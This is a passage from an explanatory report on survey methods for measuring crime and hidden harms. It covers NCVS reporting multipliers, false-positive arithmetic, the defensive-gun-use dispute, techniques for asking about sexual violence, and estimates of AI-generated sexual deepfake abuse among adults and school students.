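The interviewer then fills in a separate incident form for each event the respondent mentions. The 2005 version had 173 numbered questions, many of which the interviewer could skip depending on the answers. The form covers what happened, where, who did it, what injuries or losses followed, and whether the police found out. Analysts assign the legal category afterwards, so a respondent doesn't need to know how a robbery differs from a burglary. When someone has suffered the same thing so often that they can't tell the occasions apart, the interviewer records the details of the latest one and the number of times it happened, which the statisticians cap at ten.

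The questions cover the previous six months. People remember the last three months better, but interviews covering only three months would record half as many crimes each, so reaching the same precision would cost far more.

Respondents also report events that happened before the period the survey asks about, an error called telescoping. Someone whose bag was stolen in November may tell an interviewer in July that it happened "this year, in the winter". In the pilot studies of the 1970s, telescoping raised the victimization count by 40% to 50%, and it was worst for violent crimes and for crimes that victims had reported to the police. Interviewers visit each household repeatedly, partly to catch this error. An interviewer who hears about a stolen bag in July can look up what the household said in January and, if the events sound alike, ask whether they are the same one. For decades, statisticians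 left each household's first interview out of their estimates because they had nothing to check it against, and used it only as a baseline for the second.

That safeguard weakened in 2007, when a cost-cutting package added first interviews to the estimates. The sample also follows addresses rather than people, so when new tenants move in, their first interview has no baseline either. People who move often are also victims more often, which makes the distortion hard to separate from a real difference. A one-off opinion poll is still weaker on this point because it has no baseline for any respondent.

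### From a share to a multiplier

The survey asks about police involvement in every incident, so it measures the reporting rate directly. In 2024 the police learned of 47.9% of violent victimizations, which means there were roughly 209 in total for every 100 they heard about. This is the most recent rate available, because the preliminary 2025 figures released in October 2026 did not include one.

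The average hides a wide spread. The shares below come from Tapp and Coen, and the multipliers follow from them.

| 2024 | Police were told of | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 47.9% | 2.1 |
| Robbery | 73.4% | 1.4 |
| Simple assault | 40.4% | 2.5 |
| Rape and sexual assault | 23.6% | 4.2 |
| Violent crime against people aged 12 to 17 | 21.9% | 4.6 |
| Violent crime against people aged 65 or over | 57.6% | 1.7 |
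| Household theft other than burglary and car theft | 25.4% | 3.9 |

Suppose a city's police hear of 100 violent crimes against teenagers. The multiplier for teenagers gives an estimate of about 457 crimes, while the general multiplier gives 209. An analyst who used the general multiplier, which comes from an official source, would miss more than half of the 457 crimes.

A multiplier calculated for one year may not hold the next. The share of robberies reported to police rose from 42.4% in 2023 to 73.4% in 2024, so the multiplier fell from 2.4 to 1.4. For rape and sexual assault, the share fell from 46.0% to 23.6%, and the multiplier nearly doubled. Both changes were statistically significant by the Bureau's tests, but victims' habits probably did not change that much in a year. The Bureau was testing a new questionnaire in 2024 and gave the old one to only half the sample, which widened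 the margins of error (Lohr, 2025, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*). The share for serious violence as a whole also rose, from about half to 60%, and the crime analyst Jeff Asher thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason (*Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*). Pooling several years would give a steadier multiplier but could miss a real change.

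The 2.1 multiplier applies to crimes reported to police, but police statistics count only the crimes that police recorded, which may be fewer, as with the colleges' rape returns. Police statistics also include people whom the survey never interviews. Multiplying the police count by 2.1 therefore mixes two populations and fails to account for reported crimes that police did not record.

The number of victimizations a survey finds depends partly on how it asks about them. In 2024 the Bureau ran both the old and new versions of its questionnaire, which produced two official estimates of violent victimization for the same country and year. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives 6.7 million from the old questions and 8.2 million from the new ones. For rape and sexual assault, the estimates were about 561,000 and 911,000. Some of the gap may be sampling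 error, since the margin on the 8.2 million is about a million either way. But *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) notes that the gaps were generally larger for crimes that people tend not to report, which is the pattern better prompting should produce.

In the extreme case that police had heard of none of the additional 1.5 million crimes, they would have known of 3.2 million out of 8.2 million, or 39%, and the multiplier would be 2.6 instead of 2.1. The Bureau warns against comparing the new series with the old.

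### Errors in both directions

Victimization surveys find more crime than official records do, but they can overcount as well as undercount it. They undercount when respondents forget incidents or are reluctant to tell a stranger about them. This reluctance matters most for sexual offences, and researchers have developed specific questioning techniques to address it.

Refusals are a growing problem. In 2005, 91% of sampled households took part, and 84% of the people in them responded. By 2025 those figures were 53% and 78%, so only about 41% of the people sampled answered the survey. Statisticians give the remaining answers extra weight until the sample matches known population totals. This works if the people who refuse resemble people of the same age and sex who take part, but the estimate will be too low if victims are less willing to take part. For example, if 2% of people were victims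 and 30% of them took part, compared with 41% of everybody else, the survey would put the victimization rate at 1.5%.

Children under 12, people in prisons and nursing homes, homeless people and foreign visitors are not surveyed, though all of them can appear in police statistics, according to Lohr. Surveys can also miss harms among schoolchildren. If the adult who speaks for the household objects to an interviewer questioning a 12- or 13-year-old, that adult may answer for the child, according to the National Academies' account of the procedures. A mother who can report her son's stolen bicycle is unlikely to know about a fake nude image that he hasn't mentioned.

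Respondents inflate the count when they report events from before the period the survey asks about (telescoping), misunderstand a question, press the wrong button or, occasionally, answer as a joke. These errors have little effect on estimates of common experiences but can account for most reports of rare ones.

### When the harm is rare

If 1% of people are victims of some harm, a survey that identifies 80% of victims and wrongly counts 1% of everyone else will overstate the rate. Among 10,000 respondents, it would count 80 of the 100 victims and 99 of the 9,900 non-victims. It would report 179 victims, or 1.79%, and 55% of them would be false positives.

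Neither error rate sounds bad. The trouble is that the 1% applies to a group 99 times larger than the victims. The same questionnaire would behave quite differently with a more common harm:

| True share | Survey reports | Share of reported victims who are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 10% |
| 3% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 93% |

With these error rates, the survey overstates harms that affect fewer than about 4.8% of people and understates more common ones. A researcher could ask the same questions in two schools and overcount a harm in one while undercounting it in the other.

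The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the survey's sensitivity, the share of true victims it identifies (here 0.80), and its specificity, the share of non-victims it correctly excludes (here 0.99).

> true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

> (0.0179 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0079 ÷ 0.79 = 0.01

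The formula recovers the 1%. The numerator subtracts the people who would say yes even if nobody had been harmed, and the denominator corrects for the victims who said no.

In practice, researchers have to estimate both rates, and the corrected figure depends heavily on the false-positive rate. With a reported rate of 1.79% and a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected figure is 1.6% if the survey wrongly counts 0.5% of non-victims instead of 1%, and 0.4% if it wrongly counts 1.5%. At 2% the formula returns a negative number, which means that the assumed error rate can't be right or that chance has pushed the reported figure down. Changing the sensitivity has much less effect. Lowering it to 60%, with the false-positive rate at 1%, gives a corrected figure of 1.3%.

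Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% confidence interval around a reported rate of 1.79% runs from about 1.0% to 2.6%. After correction, the interval is zero to 2%, which is compatible with no harm. With 10,000 respondents, the corrected interval is about 0.7% to 1.3%.

Researchers can estimate a survey's sensitivity by interviewing people whose cases are already on file and counting how many mention them. The estimate is probably too high, because people who went to the police are more likely to remember the event and talk about it. The false-positive rate is harder to estimate. Researchers can ask about something that can't have happened, such as a scam involving an app that doesn't exist, and count how many people report it. This measures careless and joking answers but reveals little about honest mistakes.

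### The argument about guns

The best-known dispute over false positives concerns how often Americans use a gun to defend themselves. The NCVS estimate is about 108,000 times a year. Smaller telephone surveys give estimates of up to 2.5 million, according to *Defensive Gun Uses*, which reports a later survey of the same kind. The criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz arrived at the higher figure by interviewing 4,977 people in the early 1990s.

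David Hemenway, a public health researcher, used the arithmetic above to argue in 1997 that 2.5 million was an extreme overestimate. The United States then had roughly 190 million adults, so 2.5 million is about 1.3% of them, or some 65 people in a sample of 4,977. If the NCVS were right, the true share would be about 0.06%, or three people. Wrong answers from little more than one respondent in a hundred would account for the difference. He pointed out that people also tell pollsters about encounters with UFOs. *Defensive Gun Uses* adds that a small share of false claims could produce a large overestimate even if every real defender hid what he had done.

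Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, replied that Hemenway had considered only false claims of defensive gun use. They pointed out that many people who use guns in self-defense carry them illegally and have good reason to keep quiet, and that the survey left out adolescents. They argued that the balance between false claims and false denials is what matters, and that Hemenway had measured neither. They also thought a false claim was harder to make than a false denial, because a respondent telephoned without warning by a stranger had to give up to nineteen consistent answers about an invented event, while someone hiding a real one only had to say no.

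Hemenway also compared the survey's results with outside figures and found, for example, that its estimate of defensive gun uses against burglars seemed to exceed the number of burglaries of occupied homes in the NCVS. Kleck and Gertz replied that only about 40 of their cases involved burglary, too few to support such a comparison, and that the NCVS also misses burglaries. They added that at least fifteen other surveys had found 700,000 or more defensive uses a year.

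Kleck and Gertz are right that the accuracy of their estimate depends on the balance between false denials and false claims. But when an event is rare, few people can falsely deny it. If 0.06% of people used a gun in self-defence, false denials can lower the estimate by at most 0.06 percentage points, while a false-claim rate of 0.5% raises it by about eight times as much. Their estimate therefore holds only if false claims were very rare, and their best evidence for that is the nineteen questions. Those questions would discourage a liar, but they would not catch an honest respondent who misdates a real event from three years ago to the last year, since he can describe it well. The agreement of the fifteen surveys is weaker support than it looks, because surveys that ask everybody a direct question share this weakness.

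The low figure is also flawed because, as the National Academies explain in a comparison of the two designs, the NCVS asks about self-defence only after a respondent has mentioned a crime. It never asks directly about guns, and it misses defenders who don't mention the crime. But the same design limits the effect of false claims. If a tenth of respondents reach the self-defence question, a 1% error rate there adds 0.1 percentage points to the total instead of a full point. So the NCVS figure is probably too low and the 2.5 million too high, and the surveys alone can't show where between them the true number falls.

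### Asking the public about AI

The NCVS would pick up very little AI harm. Its core covers rape and sexual assault, robbery, assault, theft, burglary and vandalism. Making a sexual deepfake of someone fits none of these, and neither does a wrongful rejection by hiring software. The 2005 screening questions excluded threats made by telephone, which would rule out a threat made over the phone in a cloned voice.

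Polls about AI have begun to ask about harm. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents. Of these, 67% said they had encountered AI-related harm at least a few times. False information was the most common, at 61%, followed by financial fraud and deepfakes at 58% each.

Those percentages are so high that false positives of the kind that troubled the gun surveys matter little. The larger problem is that "encountered" covers both a woman who scrolled past a fake video of a politician and a woman who found her own face in a pornographic one. Applied to about 55 million British adults, 58% would be 32 million people, which is not a plausible number of deepfake victims. The figure measures how many people believe they have come across deepfakes, not how many were harmed, so dividing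 it by a count of complaints would not give a usable multiplier.

The word "believe" also matters, because respondents often can't know whether AI was involved. A passenger in a robotaxi that crashes knows, and someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice usually does too. A father who gets a call from his "daughter" asking for money may learn, once he reaches her, that the caller was an impostor, but he still doesn't know whether the voice came from software or a good mimic. A fraudulent email looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote it. A job applicant rejected by software will usually answer no, unaware that software was involved.

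These errors can cancel out by accident. Suppose 200 people in a survey received a scam message, and AI produced 60 of the messages. Half of those 60 people recognise this, and a quarter of the other 140 wrongly suspect AI. The survey counts 30 + 35 = 65 AI scams, close to the true 60, though 35 of those reports are wrong. A year later, after a wave of news stories, half of the 140 suspect AI. The count rises by more than 50%, to 100, although the number of AI scams is still 60.

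The Rogan and Gladen formula works on the first year's numbers. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.75, the corrected share is (0.325 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25, or 30%, which is 60 out of 200. But because respondents do little better than guessing, the formula divides by only 0.25, which multiplies the sampling error by four. Even if the error rates are known exactly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 56%, which is too wide to be of much use.

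A better questionnaire would copy the structure of the NCVS. Its screening questions would describe events without mentioning AI. For example, they would ask whether someone had shared a fake sexual image of the respondent, whether someone had pretended to be a relative and asked for money, or whether a company had turned down the respondent's application without a person appearing to have read it. Only respondents who said yes would get a detailed form, which would ask when it happened, what they lost and how they knew AI was involved. Researchers could publish separate totals for cases based on a company's admission, a police finding or a hunch, because these are very different kinds of evidence. For the rejected job applicant, the survey could count only the rejection, and someone would have to learn from the employer whether software was involved.

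Most such harms are rare, so measuring them requires a large, expensive sample. If 1% of adults suffered one in a given period, a typical poll of 1,000 would include about ten victims, too few to draw conclusions about their ages or whom they told. Adding questions to the NCVS would be cheaper than starting a new survey. It already carries occasional supplements on identity theft, fraud and school crime, and the federal education statistics agency pays for the school one. A supplement is more realistic than a change to the main questionnaire, which the Bureau guards closely because even minor changes can damage data on rare events.

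## How does sexual violence research get answers that people withhold?

Victims of sexual violence may not tell an interviewer about it because they feel ashamed, fear their attacker, or doubt that it was serious enough to mention. For about forty years, researchers have been designing questionnaires that these victims will answer. Much of what they learned also applies to sexual deepfakes, but many deepfake victims can't report the image because they never learn that it exists.

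### Describing the act instead of naming the crime

To answer yes to "Have you ever been raped?", a woman has to know roughly what the law means by rape, decide that her experience fits, and use the word for something her boyfriend may have done. Questions that the literature calls "behaviorally specific" avoid this by describing conduct in plain and often graphic language. Analysts decide afterwards which crime, if any, the answers describe. *Measuring the Sexual Victimization of Women* (Fisher and Cullen, 2000) traces the approach to researchers who turned the language of rape statutes into survey questions.

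The best test of question wording is in *The Sexual Victimization of College Women* (Fisher, Cullen and Turner, 2000), which compared two telephone surveys of American college women from spring 1997, one of 4,446 students and the other of 4,432. Both surveys used the same list of students, the same survey firm, female interviewers and a letter sent in advance. Both asked about the period since the academic year began, about seven months on average, and followed each yes with a detailed incident report, as in the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS).

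The two surveys differed mainly in their questions. One copied the NCVS questions, with their lists of places, weapons and people. The other had ten act-based questions, and the first was whether anyone had "made you have sexual intercourse by using force or threatening to harm you". Before these questions, the interviewer explained that the person who did this might be a friend, a boyfriend or a professor, and that the respondent might have been asleep or drunk.

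| Share of women since the start of the academic year | Act-based questions | NCVS questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rape | 1.7% | 0.16% | 11 |
| Attempted rape | 1.1% | 0.18% | 6 |
| Threat of rape | 0.3% | 0.07% | 4 |

The ratio of 11 is imprecise because it compares 74 women with only about seven. Chance could easily have made the smaller count three or fourteen, so the true ratio might be anywhere from about 5 to 25. The surveys also differed in their introductions and incident questions, so the experiment tested several changes together rather than a single phrase. The comparison survey left out a step in the real NCVS, in which staff check the coding against a written description of each sexual assault.

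Most of the elevenfold gap must arise when a woman either thinks of an event and mentions it or doesn't. Once women had described an event, reluctance to call it rape hardly changed the total, though it changed which incidents made it up. In the act-based survey, the interviewer asked about each incident whether the woman considered it a rape. Of the 86 completed rapes, women said yes for 40, no for 42 and "don't know" for 4. But they also called 42 other incidents rape, some of which were presumably attempted rapes, so they applied the label to 82 incidents, almost as many as the 86 that met the researchers' definition. Ten specific questions give a woman ten chances to think of an event and mention it. And since about nine in ten offenders were people the victim knew, a list of weapons and public places was probably a poor reminder.

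### Does broad wording count too much?

In the 1980s the psychologist Mary Koss surveyed students with questions about specific acts, and only about a quarter of the women she counted as rape victims used that word themselves. Critics have long focused on the rest. Neil Gilbert, a professor of social welfare, argued in the early 1990s that Koss had overruled these women's judgement. He also objected to a question about unwanted sex after a man had supplied alcohol or drugs, because it could count a woman who drank too much on a date and regretted the sex.

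Researchers reply that an act can be rape even if the victim doesn't call it that. A woman may avoid the word because she is embarrassed, misunderstands the law, blames herself or doesn't want to think of a friend as a rapist. Fisher and colleagues list these reasons but concede that little research shows which of them matter. The complaint about alcohol doesn't apply to their survey, which counted an incident as rape only if the man had used or threatened force. Women still declined to call about half of those incidents rape.

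The critics have a better case when a single headline figure combines very different acts. In the same survey, 15.5% of women had experienced some form of sexual victimization that academic year, which included sexual contact after "continual pestering and verbal pressure". Only 7.7% had experienced a form involving physical force or the threat of it. Both figures are useful, but a reader who sees only the larger one under the heading "sexual assault" will probably picture acts involving force or threats.

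Extrapolation is another weak point. Fisher and colleagues found that 2.8% of women had experienced a completed or attempted rape in seven months. They scaled this up to 4.9% for a full year and suggested that between a fifth and a quarter might experience one over a five-year college career. Adding up five years counts a woman twice if she is a victim in two of them, and 22.8% of the victims had experienced more than one such incident in the seven months alone. Fisher and colleagues acknowledged that the projection was problematic.

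The similar claim that one in five women is sexually assaulted at college has better support. In *Evaluating the One in Five Statistic*, Muehlenhard, Peterson and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies that asked large, representative samples of female undergraduates several questions about specific acts, and judged one in five a reasonable average. The figure covers many acts besides rape, including unwanted touching, and some of the public argument comes from people who miss this.

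### Two national surveys, one of them several times higher

The dispute looks larger in national estimates. For 2010, the NCVS estimated 188,380 rapes and sexual assaults in the United States. That year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey (NISVS) estimated that 1.27 million women had experienced a completed or attempted rape in the previous twelve months.

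The figures don't measure the same thing, and most of the differences should make the NISVS number smaller. It counts victims rather than events, covers only adult women, and leaves out sexual assaults other than rape. The National Research Council's *Estimating the Incidence of Rape and Sexual Assault* (2014) compares the surveys as closely as possible for adult women, and its NCVS figure is 209,740, about a sixth of the NISVS one. The NISVS also counted penetration when the victim was too drunk or drugged to consent, which should make its number larger. But its estimate for completed rape alone was 620,000, about three times the NCVS total for rapes, attempts and other sexual assaults together.

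The panel concluded that the NCVS was "highly likely" to be underestimating rape and sexual assault, but it could not say by how much. It also declined to name the most accurate survey because it had examined only the NCVS in depth. The NISVS had problems too. Its interviewers called people without warning, and its response rate was 34%, compared with 88% for individuals in the NCVS. It also had no earlier interview to check whether an event fell within the twelve months. The NISVS estimated that about 1.1% of American women were victims, so if half a percent of respondents had misdated an old rape or misunderstood a question, nearly half of the estimate would be wrong.

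The panel's main evidence was that other surveys kept producing higher figures than the NCVS, even when they covered fewer offences. This evidence is weaker than it seems because two of the other three national surveys interviewed each person only once. With no earlier interview to check dates against, they could share an upward bias. One of them, from 1995, estimated 876,064 rapes and attempts, with a confidence interval from below zero to 1.8 million. The college experiment is stronger evidence of an undercount because both of its surveys had the same flaw and their results still differed widely. But the experiment probably exaggerates how much wording alone can change the results of a crime survey, since the new NCVS questionnaire raised the 2024 estimate of rape and sexual assault by only about 60%.

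### Making it easier to say yes

The National Research Council identified four obstacles, which were ambiguous words, a sample poorly suited to rare events, the framing of the survey around crime, and a lack of privacy. It concluded that the Bureau could fix only the ambiguous words without damaging its measurement of other crimes.

Framing a survey around crime discourages answers from people who don't think of their experience as a crime, or who decided not to tell the police and don't want to explain that to a government interviewer. Even small changes in framing can matter. Respondents reported more drug use when the National Survey of Drug Abuse was renamed the National Survey of Drug Use and Health. The panel recommended a separate survey of sexual violence, presented in a neutral context such as health.

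Privacy is hard to provide. The NCVS interviews everyone in a household aged 12 or over, so a violent husband knows which questions his wife will hear, and he may be in the next room when she answers. The panel recommended interviewing only one person per household and letting her answer on a computer, with the questions read out through headphones. Someone across the room then can't hear the questions or her answers, and she doesn't have to say anything embarrassing to the interviewer. Interviewing one person per household reduces precision for a given budget, because reaching the household is the expensive part. The college survey asked telephone respondents questions that needed only a yes or a no, so anyone listening at their end would have heard little.

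Interviewers need training as well. The panel wanted them to learn how to introduce the subject, which words to use, and how much sympathy to show. It also recommended recording interviews so that supervisors could identify interviewers who needed more training.

Because such events are rare, it suggested drawing part of the sample from places with more victims, such as police files or emergency rooms. In its worked example, replacing some household interviews with 955 people from police files would narrow the margin of error by about a quarter at the same total cost. A deepfake survey could also recruit through a helpline, but a victim who contacted the helpline in confidence may feel betrayed if it passes on her name.

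### Hiding the answer from the interviewer

Respondents may not trust any of these protections. Indirect methods don't require that trust, because they let researchers estimate how common an experience is without learning who had it.

Stanley Warner, a statistician, proposed randomized response in 1965. In a popular variant, the respondent rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. On a 1 she must say yes, on a 6 she must say no, and on any other number she answers truthfully. A yes therefore might mean nothing more than that she rolled a 1. If π is the true share of victims, the expected share of people saying yes is

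> share saying yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

and rearranging gives

> π = (share saying yes − 1/6) ÷ (4/6)

Suppose 2,000 people take part and 413 say yes. About 333 of them will have said yes because they rolled a 1. That leaves about 80 truthful yeses from the roughly 1,333 people whose roll told them to answer honestly, or 6%. Someone who says yes has only about a 24% chance of being a victim. The 6% estimate uses a form of the Rogan and Gladen correction for survey error, but here the researcher adds the errors on purpose and knows their exact size, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 5/6 each.

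The list experiment is simpler to explain to respondents. Researchers randomly split the sample into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I moved house this year" and "I lost my phone this year", and each person says only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Someone made a fake sexual image of me". If the control group averages 1.80 and the other group 1.86, the estimated share of victims is the difference, 0.06 or 6%, because random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike.

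The difficulty is the noise from the harmless items. If answers in both groups have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error of the difference is

> √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval around 6% then runs from about −3% to 15%, so the experiment can't distinguish a harm that affects 6% of people from one that affects nobody. With the same 2,000 people, the three methods compare as follows.

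| Method | Standard error | 95% interval around 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, all answers honest | 0.5 points | 5% to 7% |
| Randomized response with a die | 1.4 points | 3% to 9% |
| List experiment | 4.5 points | −3% to 15% |

If a harm affects 6% of people and half of the victims lie when asked about it directly, the direct question would give an estimate of about 3%. That is 3 points too low, but a list experiment's estimate would typically be further off. A list experiment would need roughly 4,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a harm that affects 6%, and roughly 157,000 per group for one that affects 1%. The latter would require a larger total sample than the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) has.

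Both methods also give wrong estimates when people don't follow the rules. Respondents who roll a 1 sometimes refuse to say yes when it isn't true. If a tenth of them refuse, the estimate in the example falls from 6% to 3.5%. In a list experiment, some people pick a number without reading. If 5% of each group pick at random, their answers will average 2.5 in the longer-list group and 2 in the control group, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimate even if there are no victims.

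Researchers have tested these methods where they could check the results. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (2005), by Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, combined six studies that checked individual answers against records. People gave false answers 38% of the time under randomized response and 49% of the time under other methods. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016), Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro asked Mississippi voters how they had voted in a referendum on abortion and compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions badly underestimated the vote against the measure, while randomized response and the list experiment came closer.

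*More Is Not Always Better* (2018) reports a less encouraging test, in which Höglinger and Jann gave online participants a dice game they could cheat at. The standard forms of randomized response uncovered no more cheating than a direct question, and a newer variant made honest players look like cheats. The evidence suggests that randomized response works when participants understand it and take it seriously, which is more likely with an interviewer present than in an online panel.

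List experiments have been most useful for violence that is common. In *Method Matters* (2023), the economist Claire Cullen randomly assigned respondents in Nigeria and Rwanda to direct questions or a list experiment about partner violence. The list experiment gave higher rates than direct questions, by up to 39% in Nigeria and 100% in Rwanda. Neither indirect method helps when a victim doesn't remember the event, doesn't recognise it in the wording, or never knew about it.

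### How few victims tell anyone official

Researchers can also ask survey respondents who disclose violence whom else they told. Tia Palermo, Jennifer Bleck and Amber Peterman analyzed household surveys from 24 countries, which included 93,656 women who had experienced physical or sexual violence, for *Tip of the Iceberg* (2014). Only 7% had told a formal source such as the police, a doctor or a social service. In 20 of the 24 countries, most had told nobody. According to Stony Brook University's *Global study reveals gender based violence vastly underreported* (2013), the team estimated that police and health records could understate prevalence by a factor of 11 to 128, depending on the country. *Disclosure, reporting and help seeking among child survivors of violence*, a six-country analysis, estimates a factor of 4 to 940 for children.

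Later figures are similar. In the World Bank's *Escaping gender-based violence*, 49% of women in 44 economies who had experienced violence had never told anyone or sought help. Among those who sought help, 64% turned to their family and 9% to the police. *EU-wide survey highlights scale of psychological, economic, and cyber violence against women* (2026), from the EU's fundamental rights and gender equality agencies (FRA and EIGE), draws on more than 114,000 interviews between 2020 and 2024. Only 6.1% of women who had experienced violence by a partner had reported it to the police, compared with 11.3% of those who had experienced violence by someone else, which gives multipliers of about 16 and 9.

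The NCVS multiplier for rape and sexual assault in 2024 was only 4.2, partly because the survey asks about crime. Women who mention a rape in such a survey are more likely than most victims to see it as a crime, and so more likely to have reported it to the police. Women in the act-based college survey had told the police about fewer than 5% of completed and attempted rapes, which gives a multiplier above 20. It is therefore a mistake to combine a multiplier from a narrow survey with a prevalence figure from a broad one.

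Even the lowest reporting rates are probably too high, since people who don't tell an official are also less likely to tell an interviewer. Suppose 70 of 1,000 victims told an official and all 70 say so in the survey, but only half of the other 930 mention the violence. The survey finds 535 victims and a reporting rate of 13%, although the true rate is 7%. The multiplier, which is the number of victims for each one who told an official, is 7.6 instead of 14.3.

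The latest global figures have the same bias. *Violence against women prevalence estimates, 2023* (2025), from the World Health Organization (WHO), pools surveys from 2000 to 2023. WHO's *Violence against women* (2026) estimates that 840 million women have experienced violence by a partner or sexual violence by someone else, and that 263 million have experienced sexual violence by someone other than a partner. WHO warns that stigma probably keeps these figures well below the real prevalence.

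### What adults say about sexual deepfakes

Surveys of adults give very different estimates of deepfake abuse. One of the earliest, by Flynn and colleagues, covered 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Britain, Australia and New Zealand in 2019. According to *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 14.1% had experienced some abuse involving deepfakes or digitally altered images. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% reported being targets of deepfake pornography.

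The two studies asked about different things. The 2019 survey included any digital alteration, such as a face pasted in with ordinary editing software, and took place before apps that "undress" a photograph were widely available, so it can't serve as a baseline for AI. The 2.2% is a better guide, though the experience is rare enough for false positives to matter. For comparison, Umbach, Henry and Beard's *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which also covers more than 16,000 adults, found that 22.6% had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, a category that includes sharing real photographs without consent.

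The 2019 breakdown hints at hidden cases. In it, 11.3% of respondents reported that someone had made such an image of them, 10.4% that someone had shared one, and 10.1% that someone had threatened to share one. If many people make these images and keep them private, the first figure ought to be far larger than the others. The figures may be close because victims usually learn that an image exists when somebody shares it or threatens to. They may also be close because careless respondents ticked every box, and the totals alone can't show which explanation is right.

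Education Week (2025) reported on a survey of young people in which 27% of those who had made deepfake nudes said they had not shared them. The people in those images are unlikely to know about them, so they can hardly report them. Even a victim whose image is on a public website may find it only by chance. Disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz learned through a Google Alert that she was in deepfake pornography, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024).

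### Asking the people who make the images

People who make sexual images of someone without consent know they did it, even when the victim doesn't, so a survey of makers can find cases that a survey of victims would miss. Makers also know which tool they used, which victims often can't tell. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports on a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. In it, 3.2% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent. Another 1.4% had done so with images altered without AI, and only 0.5% were unsure whether AI was involved. The rate for AI-generated images was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States, and the overall 3.2% is consistent with an average weighted by population.

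The questions were about specific acts, such as how often, since turning 18, the respondent had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. That wording limits the survey to acts by adults against adults. It also requires people to admit to something that may be illegal. Police Professional's *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes* reports that Britain's Parliament passed a law making it an offence in June 2025. Fear of punishment may be weaker than the law suggests, since none of the perpetrators interviewed for Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* had faced legal consequences.

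Randomized response suits a confession of this kind, and the sample is large enough for it. With the die method and 7,231 people, the 95% interval around an estimate of 3.2% would run from about 2% to 4.5%. A list experiment on the same people would give a wider interval, from below zero to about 8%.

Some respondents may have exaggerated. More of those who shared images said the images showed men (56%) than women (41%), while the researcher behind the survey in the Police Professional article says that women are overwhelmingly the targets of sexual deepfake videos. The discrepancy could arise because young men send each other crude fakes of their friends, or because a few respondents found it funny to claim an offence they hadn't committed.

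The 3.2% does not estimate how many people are victims, because someone who forwards a friend's image adds a perpetrator but no new victim, and one maker may target several people. To estimate the number of victims, researchers would need to ask about making images separately from sharing them, within a fixed period, and ask how many different people each maker targeted.

Suppose 1% of a population of 100,000 adults made such an image in the past year, and they targeted an average of 1.5 people they knew. That gives 1,500 maker-victim pairs. If an average of 1.2 makers targeted each victim, there were 1,250 victims. If an act-based survey of victims finds only 500, the other 750 either don't know or won't say. Asking makers whether their victims found out would help separate the two groups. The calculation must exclude celebrities, because thousands of makers may target the same actress.

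The average of 1.5 targets per maker is the least reliable part of this estimate. In a sample of 2,000 adults, 20 makers would report about 30 targets between them. One more respondent who had made images of 100 people would raise the total to 130 and more than quadruple the estimated number of victims. Such heavy users may account for a large share of all images, and a sample of ordinary size will usually either miss them or overrepresent them.

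Searching for the images directly avoids relying on anyone's honesty. A study reported by The Markup found that nearly 16% of the women then serving in Congress appeared in AI-generated sexual imagery online. This method works for a short list of well-known people whose images are on public sites. Extending it to ordinary adults would require running millions of private faces through a search engine, and the search would still miss images that stayed on phones or in group chats.

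## How common are sexual deepfakes among school students, and how many cases do schools record?

In surveys of teenagers, up to about 6% say that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them. Nobody has measured how many of those cases schools record. Researchers have also asked teachers and principals about deepfakes, and journalists have collected cases that reached the press, but the results are hard to combine because they measure such different things.

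### Students who say it happened to them

The survey with the widest reach comes from UNICEF, the UN agency for children, with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network of groups that fight child sexual exploitation. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports the main finding, that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

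UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million children is an estimate scaled up from a survey in which far fewer reported being targeted by sexual deepfakes. UNICEF and the polling firm Ipsos questioned about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. In some countries, 1 in 25 reported it. Even if the rate had been that high everywhere, only about 440 children would have done so. UNICEF calculated the total by applying each country's rate to UN population figures and estimates of how many children use the internet.

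This is a normal way to scale up a survey, but it scales up the errors too. In a country where 40 of 1,000 children said yes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8% to 5.2%. If 1% of the children who were not victims answered yes by mistake, they would account for roughly a quarter of the 40.

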